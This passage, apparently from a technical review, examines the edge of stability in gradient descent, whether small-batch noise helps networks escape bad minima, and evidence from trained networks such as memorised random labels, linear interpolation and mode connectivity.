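x becomes −(1 + ηy)x, and y becomes y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent increases the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is tiny, y rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially and changes sign at each step. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness begins to fall, but |x| keeps growing until y drops below zero. Then |x| shrinks, and when it is small enough, the sharpness starts to rise again. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, these cycles eventually died down, leaving a steady oscillation of size √(2α/β).

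The two-weight network shows the stabilising part without any approximation. Each step multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²(1 − uv)².

The error 1 − uv appears squared, so overshooting and undershooting both reduce the difference between the squared weights, which gradient flow would leave unchanged. At a minimum, the sharpness is the square root of (u² − v²)² + 4, so a smaller difference leads to a flatter minimum.

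Suppose training starts at (2, 0.51), beside the minimum that is too sharp, with η = 0.5. The error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.02 to 0.2 within 25 steps, raising the loss from 0.0002 to 0.02. Meanwhile, u² − v² falls from 3.74 to 3.48, close to 3.46, the value at which minima have a sharpness of exactly 4. After a few more steps the oscillation starts to shrink, and the weights settle near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.76. They have moved from an unstable global minimum to a stable one through a brief rise in the loss. The cycle does not repeat, because the loss is the same all along the curve of minima and nothing drives the sharpness back up.

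For general losses, Damian and colleagues proved that a refined version of their equations tracks gradient descent, but only for a limited number of steps, of order 1/(η√α). The proof assumes that:

- progressive sharpening continues throughout
- only one eigenvalue is near the threshold
- the third derivatives change slowly enough, and several other quantities stay close to their typical size.

Under these conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The equations matched training well on small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. In some runs, especially with logistic loss, the condition on the derivatives failed and the researchers needed a more general version.

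### The average path

When several eigenvalues reach the threshold together, the oscillations along the different directions affect one another and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the average path of the weights. With one oscillating direction, their central flow is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

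where σ² is the average squared displacement and one unit of time corresponds to one step. They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β, the square of the steady oscillation in Damian and colleagues' equations. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is just gradient flow. With several directions, a matrix takes the place of σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

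The flow predicts the average weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The oscillation adds ½Sσ² to the loss on average, and since S = 2/η, the smoothed loss is

L(w) + σ²/η.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on several architectures, including a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. Its largest eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and its second largest at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights and accurately predicted both the oscillations and the smoothed loss, while gradient flow moved further and further away.

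The loss along the central flow never rises, so training makes steady progress even though the training curve is jagged. The loss falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point, because the central flow leaves out the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. A larger learning rate therefore speeds up training but restricts it to a smaller region of weight space. In the VGG example, the speedup far outweighed the slowdown from the restriction.

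The derivation is informal and is evaluated by its predictions, which become less accurate at high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors are also more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

The central flow holds the sharpness at the threshold from the moment it arrives, whereas in real training the sharpness first overshoots. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduces the overshoot with three linked equations. The midpoint of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and its direction turns towards the sharpest one. The size of the oscillation changes at the rate

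dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

with time measured so that one training step takes η units. Because x needs time to grow, the sharpness rises past 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to bring it back.

Edge Flow predicts the size of the gradient and the training loss, which it takes as the mean of the losses at the two ends. Marion tested it on four architectures with squared error and cross-entropy, using small subsets of CIFAR-10. On one convolutional network, it followed training about as well as the central flow did and also reproduced the early swings in sharpness, though not their exact timing. When Marion simulated the midpoint's path in smaller steps, the first spike in the loss disappeared but the sharpness still stabilised. The spike may therefore come from taking too large a step through a sudden turn, and self-stabilisation may not require the spike. Nobody has proved how closely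 Edge Flow follows gradient descent.

The limit on sharpness also affects which examples a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a ReLU network to distinguish cars from trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy at the same learning rate and another at half that rate, which moved the second copy away from the edge for a while. They compared the copies after equal training time (steps times learning rate). With squared error, the copy at the edge made faster progress on mislabelled images and artificial outliers, but slower progress on typical and borderline images. The effect weakened on tasks with more classes.

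### What the 2026 proofs establish

Self-stabilisation explains why training need not diverge at the edge, but not whether it eventually converges. For losses that depend only on the product of two weights, l(uv), Gan proved convergence from starting points near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold. The learning rate must be small enough, and the derivatives of l at the minimum must satisfy

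3(l‴)² > l⁗l″.

If the initial sharpness exceeds the threshold by a suitable margin, the final sharpness is just below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For the loss (u²v² − 1)², Gan's formula gives a final sharpness of about 2/η − 8η, or 199.92 when η = 0.01.

The loss ½(1 − uv)² narrowly fails this condition because both sides are zero, but Gan cites separate proofs of convergence for it. The run that started at (2, 0.51) also ended further below its threshold, at 3.76 instead of almost 4. This agrees with Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), who note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple problems such as matrix factorisation often end with a larger gap than neural networks.

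Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends the approach to networks whose minima form a continuous valley. Across the valley, the weights alternate between two sides, and a combination of third and fourth derivatives determines whether this alternation is stable. Along the valley, they drift towards lower sharpness. If the learning rate is exactly 2/S for the sharpness S at some point in the valley, and training starts close enough to that point, gradient descent converges to a minimum in the valley. The theorem assumes that:

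- the loss has continuous fourth derivatives
- the largest eigenvalue is unique everywhere in the valley
- the curvature is zero only in directions along the valley
- the alternation is stable at the chosen point
- the sharpness changes along the valley there.

Gan argues that these assumptions apply directly to real deep networks. But ReLU networks lack the required derivatives, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiments several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together. Gan also leaves open why real networks should satisfy the stability condition and what causes progressive sharpening.

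Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why the curvature approaches 2/η in the first place. Let dₖ be the k-th step, and cₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss then changes by exactly

−‖dₖ‖²(1/η − cₖ/2),

so it falls when cₖ is below 2/η and rises when cₖ is above. Adding up all the steps shows that the average of the cₖ, weighted by squared step length, is

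2/η − 2(L₀ − L_K)/E,

where L₀ − L_K is the total fall in the loss and E the sum of the squared step lengths. The fall is limited because the loss is bounded below. If E keeps growing, training must therefore take steps along which the curvature is arbitrarily close to 2/η or higher. Somewhere on each such step, the sharpness is at least as high as this curvature.

The threshold is a global attractor, as Litman calls it, only if E becomes large. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a total fall in the loss of 1, E is about 0.01 if training follows gradient flow closely, and the formula gives an average curvature near zero. If E is 0.1 instead, the formula gives 180, close to the threshold of 200. A run that converges smoothly may therefore never approach the threshold. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that if the loss first falls and then oscillates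 while the gradient stays away from zero, a similar measure of curvature must rise to 2/η "almost by definition". This does not explain why the loss starts to oscillate, which again depends on progressive sharpening.

Litman's theorem requires continuous second derivatives, so it excludes ReLU networks. It does not predict how long training stays near the edge or how fast the loss falls there.

### A stable minimum can still be a bad one

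None of these results shows that the minimum that training reaches is global. Gan's convergence proofs use only derivatives near the minimum, so they also apply to a valley of spurious minima. The loss along the central flow cannot rise, but it can level off far above the lowest possible value.

Gradient descent can sometimes settle at the worse of two solutions but not the better one, because the better one's sharpness is above the threshold. In the five-example ReLU network of Świrszcz and colleagues, the worse solution has the hidden unit off for every example, a loss of 21.2 and a sharpness of 10. This sharpness is the second derivative of the sum of the five squared errors with respect to the output bias. The better solution has a loss of 14 and a sharpness of about 25, which rescaling the unit's weights can reduce only to about 20. A learning rate of 0.15 puts the threshold at 13.3,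 so gradient descent can remain at the worse solution but cannot settle at the better one.

The limit on sharpness can also halt progress at a point that is not a minimum. If every direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness above 2/η, the central flow stops, while the actual weights continue to oscillate around that point. This probably stops gradient descent partway along the channels to infinity that Martinelli and colleagues found.

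Lowering the learning rate can help distinguish such a halt from a local minimum. The loss should drop quickly in any run that was oscillating at the edge of stability, because the oscillations shrink. If the loss then keeps falling as the sharpness rises towards its new threshold, the old learning rate was limiting progress. At a local minimum, the loss would level off again after the initial drop.

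## Batch size: does noise rescue training from local minima?

Mini-batch training usually keeps changing the weights at a local minimum where full-batch training would stop. This has led to the popular explanation that training works because noise from small batches moves the weights out of bad minima. If so, larger batches should leave training stuck at a high training loss more often. However, most of the experiments cited for this explanation found a difference in accuracy on new data rather than in training loss.

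### What the noise is

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a mini-batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Over all possible batches it averages to zero. Suppose that one component of the gradient has variance s² across single examples. For a random batch of M out of N examples, the noise in that component has variance

(s²/M) · (N − M)/(N − 1).

This variance is zero for the full batch. When M is much smaller than N, it is close to s²/M, the scaling that Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) derive in *Train longer, generalize better*. Raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 therefore cuts the variance about 32-fold and the typical size of the noise nearly sixfold.

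The effect of noise also depends on the learning rate η. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so the noise in one step has variance η²s²/M. A unit of training time contains 1/η steps, over which the variance adds up to ηs²/M. With a small enough learning rate, the noise averages out at any batch size. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that online training with a small learning rate can end in the same spurious minima as gradient flow.

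The noise also acts only where the examples' gradients differ, so it cannot reactivate a ReLU unit that is off for every example. At the unstable minima described in the XOR section, the weights keep moving, but they escape only if the noise can carry them over the surrounding rise in the loss.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, worked out how the noise changes the average path of the weights. Let C be the covariance of the weights across many runs that differ only in their batches, and H the Hessian. To first order in the learning rate, the average weights descend

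L + ½ tr(CH),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and C counts as fixed when taking the gradient. The extra term pushes the weights towards lower curvature, much as the oscillation does at the edge of stability. It favours flat regions whatever their loss, so it could also move training from a sharp minimum to a flatter one with a higher loss. The equations fail when the weights of different runs are far from normally distributed, which is likely if some runs have crossed into another valley and others have not.

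### Cheaper steps are a separate advantage

LeCun and co-workers already discussed the idea that noise can help training escape local minima in *Efficient BackProp*, a practical guide from 1998, according to *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021). Wilson and Martinez repeated the idea in 2003, but they also argued that online training is more efficient.

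The efficiency argument for online training doesn't depend on local minima. Suppose a training set consists of ten copies of the same 100 examples. Full-batch training then does ten times the necessary work to compute each gradient and updates the weights once per pass, while online training updates them 1,000 times. The more frequent updates would help even on a convex loss, so faster progress per pass isn't evidence that noise has freed training from a local minimum.

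### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known evidence that noise helps comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and small photographs, using batches of either 256 examples or 10 percent of the training data. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving.

Average training accuracy was above 98 percent for every network and both batch sizes, and on three of the six networks it was higher with large batches. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. Its training accuracy was 99.6 percent with large batches and 99.1 percent with small ones, but its test accuracy was 57.8 percent with large batches and 63.1 percent with small ones. So large batches made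 this network generalise worse, but did not trap it in a bad minimum of the training loss.

Keskar and colleagues suggested that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which generalise better. To test this, they measured how far the loss could rise within a small box around the final weights. The rise was about 9 to 220 times as large after large-batch training as after small-batch training. In this account, the noise moves the weights from one minimum with low training loss to another.

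The correlation is strong, but sharpness alone can't explain the poorer test accuracy. Dinh and co-workers pointed out in 2017 that rescaling the weights, as in the two-weight network, can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs.

### Longer training and better tuning

Hoffer and colleagues suspected that large-batch training generalised worse because it made too few weight updates. With batches 32 times larger, the same number of passes through the data gives only 1/32 as many updates. When they trained ResNet44, a 44-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training) fell from 92.83 percent with batches of 128 to 86.10 percent with batches of 4,096.

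They then changed the large-batch training in three stages. Multiplying the learning rate by √32 raised the accuracy to 89.30 percent. The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over the current batch. Computing those averages over groups of 128 images instead raised the accuracy to 90.50 percent. Finally, training for 32 times as many passes, to match the number of updates in small-batch training, raised it to 93.07 percent. Across six networks, the adapted large-batch training beat small-batch training on five and fell 0.13 points short on the sixth.

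This shows that large batches need not harm generalisation, but noise may still matter. The noise in one step has variance η²s²/M, so raising the learning rate η in proportion to √M keeps the noise at its small-batch level. Hoffer and colleagues chose the rule for that reason.

Their explanation for the extra updates did involve barriers. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. The same happens to a particle wandering over a random landscape, because the time it needs to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. But Soudry and co-workers soon found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss is convex and has no barriers. The slow growth is therefore not evidence of barriers.

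Other researchers made large batches work by tuning the learning rate. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Goyal and co-workers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps the noise per unit of training time constant, and increased it gradually at the start of training. Hoffer and colleagues found that this rule worked less well on CIFAR-10.

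The largest comparison is by Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data set and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate and any momentum separately for each batch size. In every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed to reach a target error. Further increases saved fewer steps, and eventually none.

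The pattern was the same for training error and error on new data. If large batches trapped training in bad minima, the number of steps should have started to rise, or the runs should have missed the target. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches worsen performance on new data, although larger batches may need more regularisation (measures against overfitting). They attribute most earlier disagreements to differences in tuning and in how long people trained.

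### Full-batch training that matches small batches

Even a batch of 8,192 images leaves some noise. Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by computing every gradient on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet44.

| Training method | Passes | Weight updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
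| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first gap, of about 20 points, was partly a failure to reduce the training loss. Longer training and gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, brought the full-batch training loss close to the mini-batch loss. Neither change adds noise, so training had not been stuck at a point that it needed noise to escape. The test error was still about 6 percent, compared with about 4 percent for mini-batches, and the penalty closed that gap.

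The penalty comes from a theory of mini-batch training with finite steps. To a good approximation, such training behaves as if it minimised the loss plus

(η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the batches B,

where L_B is the loss on batch B. The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the total variance of the noise. The penalty therefore favours weights at which the batches agree. At a minimum of the full loss it is zero only if every batch also has a zero gradient. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of 32 images, so it involved no random sampling.

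Other runs separated the effect of randomness from that of small batches more directly. Training with mini-batches in the same order on every pass still gave 95.25 percent. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient gave 61.41 percent in one form and 79.25 percent in another, far short of mini-batch training. Random noise was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good results in these runs.

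The training runs in the table still flipped and cropped the images at random. Geiping and colleagues also removed this noise by preparing ten fixed versions of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 percent, compared with 95.20 percent for mini-batches.

These results show that a deterministic method can reproduce the average effect of mini-batches, at least for image classifiers. That effect may still be important, since the penalty was designed to imitate it. The results also do not make full-batch training practical, because it needed ten times as many passes, plus extra computation for the penalty.

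### Critical batch size in language models

Language models test more cleanly whether noise helps optimisation. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and are usually trained on each piece of text about once. The loss on a new batch therefore also estimates the loss on new data, so the two kinds of gap are largely the same.

The critical batch size is the largest batch size at which training still makes about as much progress per token as with smaller batches, once the learning rate is adjusted. McCandlish and co-workers proposed in 2018 to estimate it with the noise scale,

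tr(Σ)/‖G‖²,

where G is the full gradient and Σ is the covariance of the gradients on single examples. In a batch of B examples, the noise has an average squared length of about tr(Σ)/B. At a batch size equal to the noise scale, the noise is therefore as long as the gradient itself. In smaller batches noise dominates, so averaging over more examples helps a lot. In larger batches the direction is already fairly accurate, and most of the extra computation is wasted.

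In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) note that this estimate assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. They instead measured the critical batch size directly by training copies of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, from saved states. They trained each copy with a different batch size for two billion tokens and looked for the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01.

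For both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch, doubled it twice, and trained OLMo 1B to a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43 percent fewer steps, so most of the noise in the original run was evidently unnecessary.

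The critical size also depends on how much data a model sees. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Hanlin Zhang and co-workers fitted in 2024, which gives a critical size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. A hundred times more data allows batches about nine times larger. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives about 1.2 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of that length with the learning rate tuned for each batch size. The best loss varied by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and one million tokens, and by 0.004 at two million. Such small differences across an eightfold range of batch sizes are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise was rescuing these runs from bad minima.

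### Batches of a single sequence

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested much smaller batches, from 4,096 text sequences down to one. They trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using four optimisers with carefully tuned settings. All four optimisers reached their lowest validation loss with the smallest batch, and the differences between optimisers grew with batch size. With one sequence per batch, even stochastic gradient descent without momentum was competitive.

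This result does not by itself show that noise rescues training, because the number of updates also differed. With 512 tokens per sequence, a batch of one allows about 1.17 million updates and a batch of 4,096 only about 286. Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches do worse because they require large steps, whose effect on the loss is harder to predict from the local slope. On GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, batches of 1 and 512 reached a similar lowest loss, but the small batch was less sensitive to the exact settings.

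Earlier studies had found that very small batches harm language models. Marek and colleagues traced one such result to a setting of Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and at each update this average keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value. With β₂ = 0.95, an update's influence halves after about 14 steps. Those steps cover about 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512, but only 14 at a batch size of one. Raising β₂ to 0.9999 at a batch size of one restored the span to about 7,000 sequences and made training stable.

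### The stochastic edge of stability

Small batches also change where training can settle, because the curvature varies from batch to batch, which lowers the stability threshold below its full-batch value of 2/η.

A single weight x with its minimum at zero is enough to show the effect. Let h be the curvature on the current batch, with average S and, for independently drawn examples, variance v/M. One step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. The average of x² shrinks only if

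η < 2/(S + v/(MS)).

If half the examples have curvature 0 and the other half have curvature 2, then S and v are both 1. The highest stable learning rate is 2 for the full batch, 1.6 for batches of four and 1 for online training. So at a given learning rate, smaller batches require flatter minima.

The average of x² can mislead because a few extreme runs may dominate it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with curvatures 1 and 3 and η = 1, in which each online step multiplies x by either 0 or −2. The average of x² doubles at each step, yet almost every run eventually draws the factor 0 and stays at the minimum.

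*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) tracks "batch sharpness" in real networks. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. Earlier work had found that batch sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there in plain stochastic gradient descent, while the ordinary sharpness can level off far below that value. This regime is called the edge of stochastic stability.

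With momentum coefficient β, Andreyev and colleagues found that training settled at a level of 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.005, these levels are 40 and 760. When they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size partway through training, the loss spiked and training settled at a new level, as expected if instability sets the limit. Their experiments used small image classifiers, including networks trained on 8,000 images.

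This offers another explanation of the flat minima that Keskar and colleagues found with small batches. Training may end up in flat regions because it cannot settle in sharp ones, whether or not noise ever lifts it over a barrier. (They used Adam, for which the exact thresholds differ.)

Two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about whether language models train at this edge when batches are small. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 saved states from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each state they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, compensated for negative curvature, and simulated a short stretch of training at various learning rates. They counted the model as at the edge if the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly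 higher one.

Most models were at the edge for much of training, but they left it when the learning rate fell far enough or the batch size was below a threshold. Across five data sets, this threshold tended to be higher when the critical batch size was higher.

Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They also used quadratic approximations, but varied both the learning rate and the batch size, and continued each simulation for 10 percent of the training data. At all three batch sizes, the model was within a factor of two of the edge for most of training. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, doubling the learning rate had about the same effect on stability as halving the batch size, which suggests that noise was the cause. At 1,024, the learning rate alone set the limit, as in full-batch training.

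They argue that Cai and colleagues missed the edge at small batch sizes because their simulations lasted at most 50 steps. An instability that builds up slowly would not appear in so few steps. In the longer test, 10 percent of the data corresponds to about 290,000 steps with batches of one sequence.

The longer test is therefore the better evidence for small batches, but it covers only one model size, and Meterez and colleagues had to exclude the most extreme 1 percent of sequences because nearly every setting diverged otherwise. Their criterion, "within a factor of two", is also looser. It includes models whose learning rate could rise by half without trouble, whereas Cai and colleagues set their batch-size threshold where the learning rate could rise by only 10 percent.

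## What measurements of large trained networks show

Researchers have also looked for bad minima by examining where the training of large networks ends. The most direct check is to compare the final training loss with the lowest possible loss, if that is known. If it isn't, they can repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, and compare the final losses. They can also measure the curvature at the end point, or how far the loss rises between two solutions. None of these three alternatives shows whether a much lower loss exists elsewhere.

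### Networks that memorise random labels

For image classifiers, the lowest possible training loss is usually known. Cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, and a network that classifies every training image correctly can get arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its outputs. Multiplying them all by the same number greater than 1 raises the probability of the correct class on every image and requires changing only the last layer. Therefore, without a penalty on the weights, a network with 100 percent training accuracy is never at a local minimum of this loss.

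Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can reach near-zero training error even with random labels. They trained five networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after replacing all the labels with random ones. Training accuracy was between 99.3 and 100 percent, while test accuracy was about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. They used the same training settings as for the true labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger network reached a training accuracy of 95.2 percent without retuning.

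Easy data therefore cannot be the whole reason these networks avoid bad minima. Their size may matter more, since all five had over 20 weights per image. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N examples with d inputs each, which comes to about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10. The proof shows only that such a solution exists. In the experiments, stochastic gradient descent found solutions that fit the random labels, although AlexNet, one of the five networks, failed to fit them when trained with a penalty on large weights.

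### Global minima that generalise badly

The same experiment makes it puzzling that these networks do well on test images after training on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that limited capacity cannot explain this if the networks can fit anything. Some solutions that fit the true labels perfectly might be useless on new images.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found such solutions by choosing a bad starting point. They made copies of the training images, blanked out random pixels in them, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit them all. Starting from the resulting weights, they then trained on the original images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 100 percent training accuracy from both this start and a random one, but its test accuracy was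 56.0 percent from this start and 84.8 percent from the random one. Training from the bad start evidently ended close to where it began, since the distance between the initial and final weights was 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start.

These figures are for plain stochastic gradient descent. When Liu and colleagues added any two of three common techniques (momentum, a weight penalty, and random cropping and flipping of the images), the starting point hardly affected test accuracy. With the weight penalty and the cropping and flipping, accuracy was 94.2 percent from the bad start and 94.7 percent from a random one.

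These networks also reach a low training loss easily. In the experiment, they fit the training data perfectly about as quickly from an initialization designed to be harmful as from a random one.

### Straight lines from start to finish

A simple way to look for obstacles is to compute the loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for seven models, and in most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. The only exceptions were the second minimum described in the first section and a low, wide barrier near the start for a convolutional network. They concluded that the tasks were "relatively easy to optimize", but warned that they had examined only models known to perform well, so their result might mean that training succeeds only where there are no obstacles.

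Later work showed that a bump on the line does not mean that training was difficult. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained classifiers on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, and kept only those that trained successfully, reaching a training loss below 0.1. With batch normalisation and stochastic gradient descent, no lines had a bump at learning rates up to 0.1, but 17 percent did at 0.3, 83 percent at 1 and 100 percent at 3. With Adam, every line had a bump at learning rates of 0.03 and above.

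A smooth fall in loss along the line is not good evidence of an easy task either. Lucas and colleagues found that the loss along lines from unrelated random starts to the same solution looked much like the loss along the line from the actual start, so its shape is little guide to the route that training took. They also proved that, for squared error, the loss must fall all the way along a line to a perfect fit if the direction in which the outputs move turns by less than 90 degrees in total. This condition concerns only the outputs along the line, and gradient descent usually takes a different path. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a steady fall in all 60 trials with small networks that solve differential equations. For the same reason, this is weak evidence of how hard those networks are to train.

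In many modern image classifiers, the loss along the straight line from the initial to the final weights stays at the level of random guessing until close to the final weights. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) traces this flat stretch to the biases. Suppose a ten-layer network starts with tiny weights and has biases only in its last layer. Halfway along the line, those biases have half their final size, but the signal from the image has passed through ten layers of halved weights and is about 1,000 times weaker. The biases then determine the output, which is the same for every image. A flat stretch on the line therefore doesn't show that training went through a plateau.

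Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether training gets stuck at the high points. For ResNet-18 runs with a bump on the line, they moved the weights to the top of the bump and trained again. The loss there was higher than at a random start, but training from there was faster and ended with better test accuracy. In other runs, training on less data lowered the bumps for parts of the network but also reduced test accuracy.

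### Paths between separately trained networks

The straight line between two solutions usually crosses a high barrier. Halfway between two separately trained copies of VGG-16, the test error on CIFAR-10 is 90 percent, the same as for random guessing. A curved path may still avoid the barrier, so the two solutions need not lie in separate valleys.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found such paths by fixing the two solutions as end points and training a third set of weights that determines the bend. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there and adjusted the bend to lower the loss. The table gives their training losses, which include a weight penalty.

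| Network and data | At the end points | Highest on the straight line | Highest on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same with a method from chemistry. The method places a chain of networks between the two solutions and moves each network toward lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain. For a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 0.0005 at the solutions and 0.0026 at the highest point of the path, compared with about 2.3 before training. The highest point is an upper limit on the barrier between the solutions, because the search can miss lower paths.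 Barriers shrank as networks became wider and especially deeper, and were higher on CIFAR-100. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) also reports generally lower barriers in larger networks, using a method based on how long pairs of noisy trajectories take to meet.

Draxler and colleagues use the XOR network to suggest why spare capacity helps. Swapping its two hidden units gives a second solution, but any gradual change from one solution to the other misclassifies at least one pattern. Adding a third hidden unit removes this barrier because it can take over the role of one of the original units, which can then move to its new position while its output weight is zero. The proofs that wide networks have a single connected valley use the same idea.

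In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss regions with several dimensions, not just thin paths, that connect many separately trained networks.

A low-loss path between two solutions shows that they share a valley, but not how deep that valley is. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments, the smallest network ended at a loss of about 1.6 on CIFAR-100, and the highest loss on the path between its solutions was about 1.9. The path does not show whether that network could have reached a loss below 1.6. The method also starts from solutions that training has found, so it cannot detect bad minima that training never reaches.

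### Reordering the neurons

Some barriers on straight lines exist only because similar units are in different positions in the two networks. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings of its hidden units. In 2021, Entezari and co-workers conjectured that, once the units are suitably reordered, the straight line between most solutions found by training has no barrier.

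*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced fast methods of searching for such an ordering. One method goes through the layers repeatedly, reordering the second network's units so that its weights match those of the first as closely as possible. This removed the barrier on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 for a much widened ResNet-20. At ordinary width, barriers remained on CIFAR-10, though the search may have missed a better ordering. On ImageNet, the method lowered the barrier by 67 percent.

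Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the landscape often has nearly a single basin once reordering of hidden units is accounted for. But they also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss path, so the result depends on which solutions training finds. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) adds that the evidence covers only pairs of networks. A single basin would require an ordering of each network that connects it to all the others, but an ordering that connects it to one network may not connect it to another.

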